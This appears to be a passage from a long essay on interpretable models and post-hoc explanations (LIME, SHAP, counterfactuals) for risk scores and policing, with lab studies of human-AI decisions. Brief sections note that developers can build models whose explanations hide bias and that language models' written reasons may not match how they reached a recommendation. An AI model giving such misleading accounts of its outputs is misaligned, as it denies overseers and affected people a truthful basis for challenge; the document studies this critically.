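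In this way, both an interpretable model and a black box can predict rearrest correctly but be wrong about crime. Prior offences, the main input in the CORELS lists, also come from these records. Angelino and colleagues report that Black defendants in the Broward data averaged 4.4 past crimes and white defendants 2.6, and that the Black defendants tended to be younger. They suggest that these differences explain why CORELS, like COMPAS, wrongly flagged more Black defendants. Researchers can't tell from the records how much of the difference in past crimes comes from conduct and how much from policing. Dressel and Farid, quoted by Holsinger and colleagues, write that Black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences.

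Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the problem in Kentucky by counting a new charge only if it led to a conviction. This excludes people whom police arrested but courts cleared. It can't add undetected offences, so it would not help in the example of the two districts.

The same difficulty affects models of police searches. Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS on New York City's stop-and-frisk records to predict whether officers would find a weapon. In one set of 325,800 people whom officers had frisked or searched, officers found a weapon in about 3 per cent of cases. One of the lists predicts a weapon if the officer saw a suspicious object or if the stop took place on the transit system, and otherwise predicts none. The list is clear, but its data cover only people whom officers had already chosen to search. If officers searched more selectively on the transit system than in the street,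 the transit condition partly reflects how they chose whom to search. The researchers warn that their models only predict and are not suitable for making policy.

On a smaller set of these records, the models also made different kinds of mistakes. Logistic regression and two more complex methods found the highest share of weapons but wrongly flagged the most people without one. CORELS found a moderate share and wrongly flagged relatively few people. Neither result is simply more accurate, so a police force would have to decide how many fruitless searches it would accept for each weapon found.

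### A legal presumption for interpretable models

Garrett and Rudin want the law to presume that any AI in a criminal case will be a glass box. The government would need strong evidence to justify using a model that lawyers, judges and jurors could not fully understand. By contrast, New York's highest court has put the burden on the defence, which must show a "particularized" need to see inside a DNA program. Garrett and Rudin don't assume that criminal courts should use AI at all.

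Rudin's 2018 article proposed two rules for high-stakes decisions in general. The stricter rule would ban a black box if an interpretable model performed equally well. The milder rule would require anyone who introduced a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The milder rule seems easier to start with because it requires only information, and it would force developers to try interpretable methods. But a company would have little reason to try hard to make them accurate, so an independent analyst should run the comparison.

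The most common objection to rules favoring interpretable models is that they would make tools less accurate. Garrett and Rudin quote the legal scholar Michael Rich, who writes that an interpretable model is "necessarily simpler" and so often less accurate. For risk scores, the evidence from Florida and Kentucky rebuts this claim fairly well. Rich is probably right about facial recognition, which is why a presumption against complex systems is better than a ban. A presumption lets the police prove that they need such a system.

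Garrett and Rudin go further and claim that black boxes perform "predictably worse" in criminal justice, because its data are full of errors that nobody can spot through an opaque model. Experience with New York's electricity grid supports this claim, but direct comparisons have mostly found the two kinds of model about equally accurate. Those comparisons used fixed datasets, however, so they could not measure the benefit of correcting errors during model development.

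It is also unclear how a government could prove that no good interpretable model exists, because there are more possible models than anyone could try. CORELS partly solves this by proving that its rule list is the best available, so officials could state exactly how much less accurate the best short list is than their black box on the training data. The proof covers only the conditions officials gave the program, so the defence would need the right to suggest others.

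Companies may stop developing tools if they have to reveal how the tools work. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* acknowledges that a rule applied too broadly could have this effect, and suggests paying developers a lump sum and then releasing the model to the public. Losing commercial rearrest scores would matter little, because free models already match COMPAS in accuracy. Losing facial recognition or DNA software could be serious, because these tools cost more to develop and have no simple substitute.

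Rudin has a less convincing answer to the worry that people will game a published model. She argues that a well-designed score should reward only real improvement, so that someone who raises their credit score has become a better borrower. That works when the inputs are the behavior the score is meant to judge, but not when they are only indirect evidence of it, like water use in fraud detection.

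Courts would also have to decide what "fully understand" means. A juror could apply the three Broward rules in a minute but might give up on 14 curves that a trained analyst would find clear. A standard based on what jurors can follow would exclude the additive models that came closest to the black boxes in Kentucky, while one based on what analysts can follow would do little for a defendant without an expert. One workable test would be whether a defence lawyer, given the client's record and the published model, can reproduce the score and work out how correcting an error would change it.

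A model could pass that test and still be unfit for use. The three Broward rules would pass easily, but a judge would still have to ask whether a count of prior offences in that county measures what Daniel and Maria did or how closely the police watched them.

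## Mathematical and computational tests of after-the-fact explanations

Some agencies will keep using black boxes, either because they have already paid for them or because, as with facial recognition, no interpretable model is as accurate. If a suspect asks why the model gave its output, the agency can offer only an after-the-fact explanation. Computer scientists have used proofs and experiments on stored data to test how well the common kinds of explanation match the models.

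### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) imitates a black box with a simple model, but only for cases close to the one in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. For a risk score, an analyst would:

1. describe the person in terms a reader can follow, such as "under 25" or "has prior arrests"
2. make thousands of altered copies of the record, switching some of these facts off at random
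3. run the black box on every copy
4. give more weight to the copies that are most like the real record
5. fit a short weighted sum to the black box's outputs and report its weights as the explanation.

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*).

*L* measures how badly *g* imitates the black box *f*, π gives nearby copies more weight, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In practice, the analyst usually just limits the number of factors. Explaining one output of a forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies, took under three seconds on a laptop, so the method would have been fast enough for HART's 509 trees.

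Someone has to decide how close a copy must be to count as similar. For a 30-year-old, age might seem hardly to matter in a narrow neighbourhood but to matter a great deal in a wide one that includes teenagers. The random copies also add uncertainty, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out, so two runs on the same person can produce different lists. If the black box's output curves sharply even among very similar people, no weighted sum will fit it well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user.

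### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes the difference between a person's score and a reference score and divides it among the inputs. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based the method on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose a model estimates the risk of rearrest from two facts:

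| | No prior arrests | Prior arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 20% | 40% |
| Young | 30% | 70% |

A young defendant with prior arrests has a predicted risk of 70 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for an older person with none. To divide the 50-point difference between his youth and his prior arrests, SHAP adds the two facts one at a time, in each possible order, and averages the results. If youth comes first, it raises the risk from 20 to 30 per cent, adding 10 points, and prior arrests add the other 40. If prior arrests come first, they raise the risk from 20 to 40 per cent, adding 20 points, and youth adds the other 30. On average, youth adds 20 points and prior arrests add 30.

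With *n* inputs, the credit for input *i* is

Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ].

*S* is a set of inputs other than *i*, the sum covers every such set, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when given only the inputs in *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only way to divide the points that has three properties. The credits add up to the whole difference, a missing input gets no credit, and an input's credit never falls when the model changes to give that input more effect. But these properties don't determine which reference to use. If the analyst compares the defendant with a young person who has no prior arrests, the starting score is 30 per cent. Both people are young, so youth gets 0 points and prior arrests get all 40.

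Both answers are correct, but the defendant would learn different things from them. His lawyer might object to the first on the grounds that the court is punishing him for being 19. The second would suggest that his age had nothing to do with it.

SHAP usually starts from the average score. Suppose that in the defendant's county 50 per cent of people have neither factor, 20 per cent are only young, 20 per cent have only prior arrests and 10 per cent have both. The average score is then 31 per cent, and SHAP attributes 16 points to youth and 23 to prior arrests. This third answer is also correct, although nobody in the county has a score of 31 per cent. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the average may not match any possible person. *The Explanation Game* (2019) recommends that whoever asks for the explanation should deliberately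 choose the reference. It also notes that an input can count against someone relative to one reference and in their favour relative to another. Being 30, for example, usually lowers a risk score compared with 20-year-olds and raises it compared with 50-year-olds.

Another choice is how to calculate *v*(*S*), because most models can't run with inputs missing. An analyst can fill the gaps with values taken at random from other people, but this may create unrealistic people, such as an 18-year-old with 15 felony convictions. Taking values only from people who share the defendant's known facts avoids this problem, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite research showing that it can give a lot of credit to an input the model ignores. For example, a model that never uses race could appear to use it because race is correlated with arrests.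 Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent, which age and criminal record are not.

### Counterfactual explanations

If a court treats 50 per cent or more as high risk, the young defendant's high-risk rating has two counterfactual explanations. He would have scored 30 per cent without his prior arrests, or 40 per cent if he had been older, and either score is below the threshold.

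Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, find such changes by searching for the altered record *x*′ that minimises

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

The first term is small when the model's output for the altered record is close to the desired output *y*′, and the second is small when the altered record is close to the real one, *x*. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to *y*′.

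The results depend heavily on how the analyst measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam results. One student with a below-average prediction had an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With a plain measure of distance, the search raised his grade average to 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at 4. The researchers then divided each change by how much that input typically varies between students. This time the search left his grade average unchanged and raised his exam score to 34.9, which is possible.

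The same experiment shows that a counterfactual explanation can reveal discrimination or miss it. The explanations for two Black students changed their race as well as their exam scores, so the network's predictions for them depended on race. The explanations for three white students changed only their exam scores, although the same network made the predictions. A defendant therefore cannot conclude that race made no difference just because the explanation does not mention it.

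Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual by entering the altered record. Counterfactuals also suit people who suspect a mistake. Rodríguez needed only one, his COMPAS score with question 19 corrected. They are less useful as advice, because people cannot change most inputs to a risk score. Borrowers can change more about their records, but Rudin objects in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a lender cannot know which of several changes would be easiest for a particular person.

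### Measures of quality

A good explanation has at least four qualities, and researchers have ways of measuring most of them.

| Quality | Meaning | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The explanation matches what the model computes | Share of similar cases in which the imitation and the model agree |
| Stability | Similar people get similar explanations, and so does one person on two runs | Largest change in the explanation for a small change in the record |
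| Simplicity | A reader can take it in | Number of factors |
| Usefulness for a challenge | The person can find a wrong fact and show what it did to the score | Share of planted errors that people find and correct |

Improving one quality of an explanation often makes another worse. LIME's formula explicitly trades fidelity for simplicity, and SHAP makes the same trade less visibly. In the model of rearrest, youth alone adds 10 points and prior arrests alone add 20, but together they add 50. SHAP splits the extra 20 points equally between the two factors. Suppose the defendant discovers that the prior arrests belong to another man. SHAP attributed 30 points to them, so he would expect his score to fall from 70 to 40 per cent, but the model would give him 30 per cent. The explanation was correct, short and easy to read, but he could not use it to work out how much the mistake had raised his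 score.

An explanation can be stable and wrong. If a program attributed every defendant's score 40 per cent to age and 60 per cent to criminal record, no change to anyone's record would alter the explanation. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) shows that its own stability measure can reach its maximum for completely unfaithful explanations. The measure can also be low for faithful explanations if two factors matter almost equally and random error keeps reversing their order. For some models, a faithful explanation has to be unstable. On the Public Safety Assessment, a person loses two points toward the new-arrest score on turning 23, so a faithful explanation has to change on that birthday.

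Stability can also conflict with usefulness. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a proof by Fokkema and others that attributions which change smoothly from person to person can fail to show people near a decision threshold how to change the outcome. The best way to change it may switch abruptly there, and a smooth explanation can't reflect that. Simple explanations can also make decisions harder to challenge, since a letter that lists only the four most important factors won't help someone whose record is wrong about the eleventh.

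*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) treats fidelity and stability scores as proxies for usefulness that researchers still need to check with practitioners, who in this study were professional analysts reviewing financial transactions.

### A misleading imitation of COMPAS

ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS included a regression that estimated scores from defendants' age, sex, race and criminal record. The regression gave Black defendants higher scores than similar white defendants, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did the same. Rudin argues that this mistook an approximation of COMPAS for COMPAS itself. Two models can produce nearly the same scores from different inputs, and if race is correlated with age and arrests, an approximation can use race as a proxy for other factors.

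The regression modeled scores as falling in a straight line with age. If scores actually fall steeply among young defendants and more slowly among older ones, a straight line will underestimate the scores of the youngest. The youngest defendants in the Florida data were more often Black, so the regression could offset this underestimate by adding points for being Black, even if COMPAS did not.

Rudin and colleagues tried to recover the real curve by tracing the lowest score at each age. This works if every other part of the formula can only add to the score and if, for most ages, somebody gave the least risky answer to everything else. Under these assumptions, each extra year lowered the raw violence score by about 0.2 until the age of 22, but by only 0.025 after 48. When they subtracted the effect of age, they found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race.

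The researchers had none of the answers about work, education or drugs, and they admit that only the company could verify their reconstruction. They showed that ProPublica's regression was a poor basis for its conclusion about race, but they did not show that COMPAS ignores race. ProPublica's error rates do not depend on the regression.

Rudin concludes much more broadly that after-the-fact explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model. This is convincing for imitations of a whole model, but less so for a single counterfactual, which can be true without describing the rest of the model. If the court's computer gives 30 per cent when a clerk removes the prior arrests, that is a fact about the model. Rudin also suggests calling imitations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which would have made ProPublica's mistake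 harder to make.

### Disagreement among methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. They cared most about whether two methods picked the same top factors, put them in the same order, and agreed on whether each factor raised or lowered the score.

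The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP. In one test, they trained models to predict whether COMPAS had rated each of 4,937 defendants high or low risk, using seven facts about each defendant. They measured agreement between methods by rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the factors in the same order and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. When the model was a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that factors near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.

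Agreement looked better when the researchers counted only how many of the top five factors two methods shared, but with seven factors in total, any two lists of five share at least three, so even random picks would score at least 60 per cent. On news articles, where every word is a factor, most pairs of methods agreed on the identity and position of fewer than one in ten of the top words. Disagreement also tended to be similar or greater for neural networks than for logistic regression, so explanations may be least consistent for the models where they are most needed.

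Some of this disagreement is harmless in theory, because several of the methods measure how the score would respond to a tiny change in an input, while SHAP compares the person with a reference group. But users do not seem to know which of these they are asking about. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations for the same defendant, 86 per cent of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or gave no way of deciding. A custody officer or defence lawyer is unlikely to resolve such conflicts better than these practitioners did.

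### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a large class of feature attribution methods that includes SHAP, an attribution may be no better than guessing, even for predicting how a model's output would change if an input changed slightly.

Suppose a model uses only age, the average score is 30 per cent and a 25-year-old scores 50 per cent. SHAP must divide the whole difference among the inputs, so it attributes all 20 points to age, whether the model's curve is rising or falling at 25. The attribution therefore cannot show whether the same person would score higher or lower at 26.

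The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Imagine someone who looks at an attribution and guesses whether raising the input would raise or lower the score. Let *a* be the chance of guessing correctly for the least favourable model in which the score rises, and *b* the same chance for the least favourable model in which it falls. The theorem states that

*a* + *b* ≤ 1.

A coin toss gives half plus half, which is already 1.

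The proof assumes that the credits add up to the difference from the reference, and that when a model adds up separate effects, each input gets the credit it would get alone. It also assumes that the inputs vary more or less continuously, that the reference group includes people unlike the person in question, and that the family of models is flexible enough to behave one way near that person and another way further away, as neural networks can. The theorem doesn't apply to a simple weighted sum, for which most attribution methods give the right answer. It also doesn't strictly cover random forests like HART, because their outputs change in jumps, although the example with age works for any kind of model.

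The theorem concerns the least favourable models, so real ones might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, none of which concerned crime. Five datasets contained tables and three contained images. SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and methods that measure the slope of the score at a single point sometimes did much better on the tables, but nobody could have known in advance when they would.

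The researchers recommend a simpler approach of deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly with the input changed. For ten inputs, about 20,000 runs gave a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting whether a 5 per cent change in an input moved the output by more than 1 per cent, provided the output could not change too abruptly. A computer can do that many runs quickly. Rodríguez had to attempt something similar without access to the software. A court could order a company to run altered records for the defence without making it reveal its code.

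### Explanations from an opponent

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, where the people giving and receiving an explanation want the same thing, from adversarial ones, where they do not. A company fixing its own model wants the most revealing explanation it can get, whereas a bank that has refused a loan would prefer one the customer can't dispute.

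The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference group, and even which of several equally accurate models to explain. Bordt and colleagues ran four methods on the same prediction by the same model, and SHAP gave great weight to the first factor while another method ranked the ninth factor highest. On a common credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. In another test, two models agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, but SHAP produced different explanations for a prediction they shared. A developer can also design a model so that its explanations conceal bias.

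Their most worrying example was a model for diagnosing breast cancer that was right 96 per cent of the time. When they retrained it on random diagnoses, it became useless, but its SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart from those of the accurate version. A defendant given such an explanation could not tell from it whether the model worked.

Police work includes both kinds of setting. An analyst who checks a force's own burglary forecasts is cooperating with the developers, but a suspect who disputes a HART forecast faces a force that wants its decision to stand. A law that fixed the explanation method and reference group in advance would stop the force from picking a convenient explanation after the decision, but the force could still choose the model. Bordt and colleagues conclude that examiners should usually test the decisions directly, and that a society unwilling to give the owner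 of a black box this much discretion has to forbid the black box.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) adds that a person who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation of the model, not the model itself. If the challenge succeeds, a police force could produce another explanation without changing the score.

### Uses for imperfect explanations

Bordt and colleagues accept the main argument for explanations, which is that they help developers find faults. An inexact explanation can still make a developer suspicious. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a program that classified online messages as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94 per cent accuracy on messages held back for testing. LIME showed that the program relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those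 were about atheism. The accuracy test did not reveal the problem because the test messages had the same pattern.

Even Rudin agrees that an explanation would have exposed a similar fault in a medical model, which relied on the word "portable" printed on some X-ray images. A police model that reads case files could likewise treat the name of a form as a sign of guilt because only the serious crime unit uses that form.

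*Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) turns this kind of check into a routine. The developers first train a model that they don't intend to deploy. They run SHAP on the training data to find words with an unusually large influence on predictions that a patient will go home, then hide the suspicious ones before training the real model. For instance, they hide "tomorrow" in "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled." The routine hides only words related to those on a list prepared in advance, so it would miss a revealing word that nobody had anticipated.

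Developers can work with imperfect explanations because they can test them. If SHAP points to the wrong word, they lose a little time retraining the model. A defendant usually gets one explanation and no access to the model, so he cannot test whether the explanation is accurate.

Several newer methods address the criticisms more directly. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. In the example of the young defendant, a good report would state that the 20 points for youth were relative to an older person with no prior arrests. Including this takes almost no effort and would prevent a lot of confusion.

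Attribution methods for image models highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the output, but changes too small to see can completely alter the highlighting. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) presents a technique that works with any attribution method and can certify whether a pixel's importance will stay the same under any change below a set size. Stable highlighting may still explain very little. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky in which the highlighted areas are nearly the same whether the method is explaining the label "Siberian husky" or the label "transverse flute". Similarly, a detective could not tell whether a facial recognition match was right from seeing the eyes highlighted.

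*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) describes a system that checks the fidelity and stability of an explanation as well as the reliability of the prediction, because a reliable prediction can come with a wrong explanation and the user would have no way to tell. The system withholds its guarantee when a case is too different from those it was tested on. The guarantee assumes that new cases differ from the earlier ones only to a limited extent, so a police force that bought a model built in another state might often get no certified explanation. A suspect would at least know that the explanation was not certified, and his lawyer could argue that the force should not rely on a score it could not explain.

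### Reasons written by language models

A language model can write reasons for its output whenever an officer asks. It writes them the same way it writes any other text, by predicting which words are likely to come next. If it has already recommended an arrest, it writes reasons that fit that recommendation. If it writes the reasons first, they can influence the recommendation, but so can anything else in the file, including facts the reasons leave out.

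*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes the difficulty of explaining language models to their training, which rewards good predictions without tying the calculation to anything a person could read. Some methods try to identify the words, concepts or training documents behind an output after training. The paper finds that each can succeed but none is guaranteed to. Even a faithful explanation may be somewhat arbitrary, because an equally good model might have reached the same answer on other grounds. A model's written explanations of its own outputs deserve even less trust than these methods, because they are not derived from its internal calculations.

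An analyst can test a model's written reasons by changing one fact at a time. Suppose a model reads a burglary file and recommends arresting a man, citing two earlier burglaries and a sighting near the house. The analyst makes a second version of the file, changing only his postcode. Language models can give different answers to identical questions, so she runs each version 100 times. If the model recommends an arrest 80 times with one postcode and 45 times with the other, the postcode almost certainly affects the recommendation. If none of the written reasons mentions it, they are not a faithful account of what produced the recommendation. If the two totals are about the same, she has ruled out the postcode for files like this one, but not the man's name, his age or the order of the documents.

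Testing every fact in a long file this way takes many runs. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) finds Shapley calculations prohibitively slow for models that write long answers, but practical for compact models that choose from fixed options in a single step. In medical examples, the calculations reliably separated real clinical signs from misleading details. A police force that only needs to sort incoming reports by urgency could therefore use a compact model and get testable explanations. It would still have to test the exact questions it plans to use, because several of the seven models in the study changed their answers when asked more than one question at once. The confidence figures the models display can also be misleading.

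A police summary should match its sources, and an officer can check that without knowing the model's reasons. Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because the officer has to read the sources, not just the summary. Asking the model why it left out a witness doesn't help much, because its answer will be plausible but may have nothing to do with the actual reason.

A recommendation has no such source to match, but the officer can still check each claim in the written reasons, such as whether the man committed two burglaries and whether someone saw him near the house. If the claims are true and would justify an arrest, the officer can adopt them as his own grounds. If he copies them into his report without checking, the court will read an explanation that may not describe how the model reached its recommendation or why the officer acted on it. The force should also keep the files,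 the instructions and the exact version of the model, so that a defence expert can rerun it with a different postcode.

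## Laboratory experiments with lay participants

An explanation can describe a model perfectly and still not help the person who reads it. To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers randomly choose which participants see one, or the order in which they see things, and compare their decisions. Most participants are lay people who sign up on websites that pay for small tasks. Researchers can easily recruit hundreds of them, so these experiments can detect effects too small to detect in a study of a few dozen judges.

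### Clear models and missed errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports some of the most influential early experiments. In four experiments, 3,800 people in total used a model to help them estimate what apartments in one neighbourhood had sold for. The model used either two facts about each apartment, its floor area and number of bathrooms, or eight. Some participants saw how much each fact added to the price, and others saw only the predicted price. The versions predicted the same prices for almost every apartment, so any difference in people's estimates came from how the researchers presented the model.

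Participants who could see inside the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than people with the eight-fact black box followed theirs, although they would have done better on average by accepting the model's price estimates.

Clear models also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw a clear model stayed closer to the inflated price than those who saw a black box. If clarity had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about three times in a thousand. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices at a tenth of the New York level, gave the same result.

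In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model. The researchers then measured the "weight of advice",

|*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|,

where *u*₁ is the person's first estimate, *m* the model's prediction and *u*₂ the final estimate. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. The weight did not differ significantly between the clear two-fact model and the eight-fact black box. This time, clear models did not make people worse at correcting the mistake.

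In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, the clear model did harm again unless a message told participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers think that all the numbers in a clear model distract people from oddities in the case.

A judge reading the PSA's points table could make a similar mistake. If someone with no record faces a serious violent charge, a column of zeros may distract the judge from the charge. A short warning on the report might be more useful to the judge than the full table. Clear models are still useful to the people who test them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which apartments the model would misprice because they could read its weight for bathrooms.

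*How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020) found a similar problem with image recognition. Participants tried to guess which wrong label a model had given a photograph. In one experiment, they were right 73 per cent of the time without a visual explanation and 63 per cent with one.

### Pretrial risk, reoffending and review ratings

In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran early experiments closer to criminal justice, in which lay people estimated pretrial risk with an algorithm's help. In one condition, participants made their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's, and in another they received an explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) cites the finding that deciding first improved performance. The third apartment experiment also gives this idea some support.

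Wang and Yin tested explanations on predictions of reoffending. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) lists their work among the experiments in which explanations led to more appropriate reliance on AI, but also describes conflicting results about which style of explanation works. In a stock-trading task, for example, people followed a confident but mistaken AI more often when the explanation showed similar examples than when it listed features or rules.

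In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked whether a person and an AI could do better together than either alone. Participants received advice from a language model and judged whether book and beer reviews were positive. Guo, Ustun and Hullman re-analysed the data in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) and found that adding any of four kinds of explanation to the advice changed people's accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

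### Pooled results

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores between people. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

People with AI help did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The outcome depended heavily on whether the people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In the same researchers' test on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together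 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

Explanations made no significant difference to the gain over unaided people, which was 0.62 in experiments with explanations and 0.65 in those without, according to the supplementary results of Vaccaro and colleagues. Courts should care most about the comparison with unaided people, because a judge has to make the decision whether or not the AI would do better alone. But the two figures are averages across different experiments, so they could hide explanations that helped in some tasks and did harm in others.

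In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) sorted the same studies by whether participants were told the right answer after each case. When people received explanations without this feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.30), although the plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may be no benefit.

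Explanations were more useful in the studies that gave participants feedback. This is the main change since 2024, but it is tentative. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. If feedback is what makes explanations useful, they are poorly suited to courts, because a judge may wait two years to learn whether a released defendant reoffended and never learns what a detained defendant would have done.

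People's judgments can also be combined with an AI's without showing them its advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared this method with giving people explained advice. The 16 comparisons covered 1,423 people and 50,390 decisions, and the combined judgments were more accurate in 11. They were less accurate in some comparisons that involved fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51.1 per cent of the time. A judge could borrow part of this method by writing down a provisional decision before seeing a score. But a formula could hardly settle a disagreement between the judge and the score, because the judge has to give reasons for the decision.

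### How much an explanation could help

Guo and colleagues show how to determine, before testing an explanation, whether it could improve a decision. An analyst lists the possible outcomes, the available actions and the payoff from each action under each outcome. The analyst then imagines an ideal reader who knows how often each set of facts occurs with each outcome and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff.

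Let *R*(∅) be this reader's average payoff when the reader knows only how common each outcome is, and *R*(*X*) the average payoff when the reader also sees the facts *X* of each case. The theoretic value of an explanation is

*R*(*X*) − *R*(∅).

This measures how much there is to gain from telling cases apart, so it is the same for every explanation. An explanation calculated from the facts and the model's output cannot help the ideal reader, who has already drawn everything useful from the facts. It can help real people only because they miss some of the useful information in those facts.

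To find out how much they miss, the analyst collects decisions that people make without the explanation. Let *R*(*H*) be the best average payoff the ideal reader could achieve by knowing those decisions and nothing else about each case. The difference *R*(*X*) − *R*(*H*) is the value of the information that people have not used. Finally, an experiment measures how much people's average payoff changes when they see the explanation.

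Suppose 60 of every 100 defendants are not rearrested, and each correct prediction earns one point. Predicting no rearrest for everyone scores 60. If the ideal reader could score 70 using the files, the theoretic value is 10 points. If people's own predictions already contain enough information to score 68, only two points' worth remains unused, so even a perfectly faithful explanation could add very little.

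Two well-known experiments had different results because explanations could add more to participants' own decisions in one than in the other. In a 2019 study by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Their unaided decisions contained only about a fifth of the useful information in the text, so explanations could add a lot. In the other experiment, participants could already tell whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative, and most of the explanations added almost no new information.

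| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Highlighted words | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Randomly highlighted words | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to +1 | −1 to 2 |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 | −3 to 1 |

In the third row, highlighting random words raised accuracy almost as much as the real highlighting did, even though random highlighting gives no information about how the model works. This makes it hard to credit the explanations for the improvement. Perhaps any highlighting made people look harder at the text, or made the advice seem more credible, which helps people who are little better than chance if the model is much better. The framework shows that there was room for improvement, but not that people improved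 by understanding the model.

The same reasoning suggests that explanations of rearrest scores can improve accuracy only slightly in Broward County, where COMPAS was barely more accurate than a rule that predicted no rearrest for anyone. Unless the records contain patterns that none of the models found, an explanation could add at most a few percentage points. Explanations may help more if a court considers one kind of error much worse than the other, or if they help a judge combine the score with facts outside the records.

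Guo and colleagues recommend first testing a sample of people without explanations. An agency could use this inexpensive test to avoid buying an explanation tool for a task in which its staff would gain nothing from one.

### Whether people read explanations

Useful information also has to be presented so that people take it in. Spillner and colleagues analysed decisions by 283 people who predicted whether university students in Portugal would drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a first judgement, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, and the rest saw the most important facts presented as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text.

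Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent for first choices to 72.3 per cent for final ones. The AI's accuracy was about 73 per cent, so participants could have done as well by always following it. They spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion in 45 per cent of cases.

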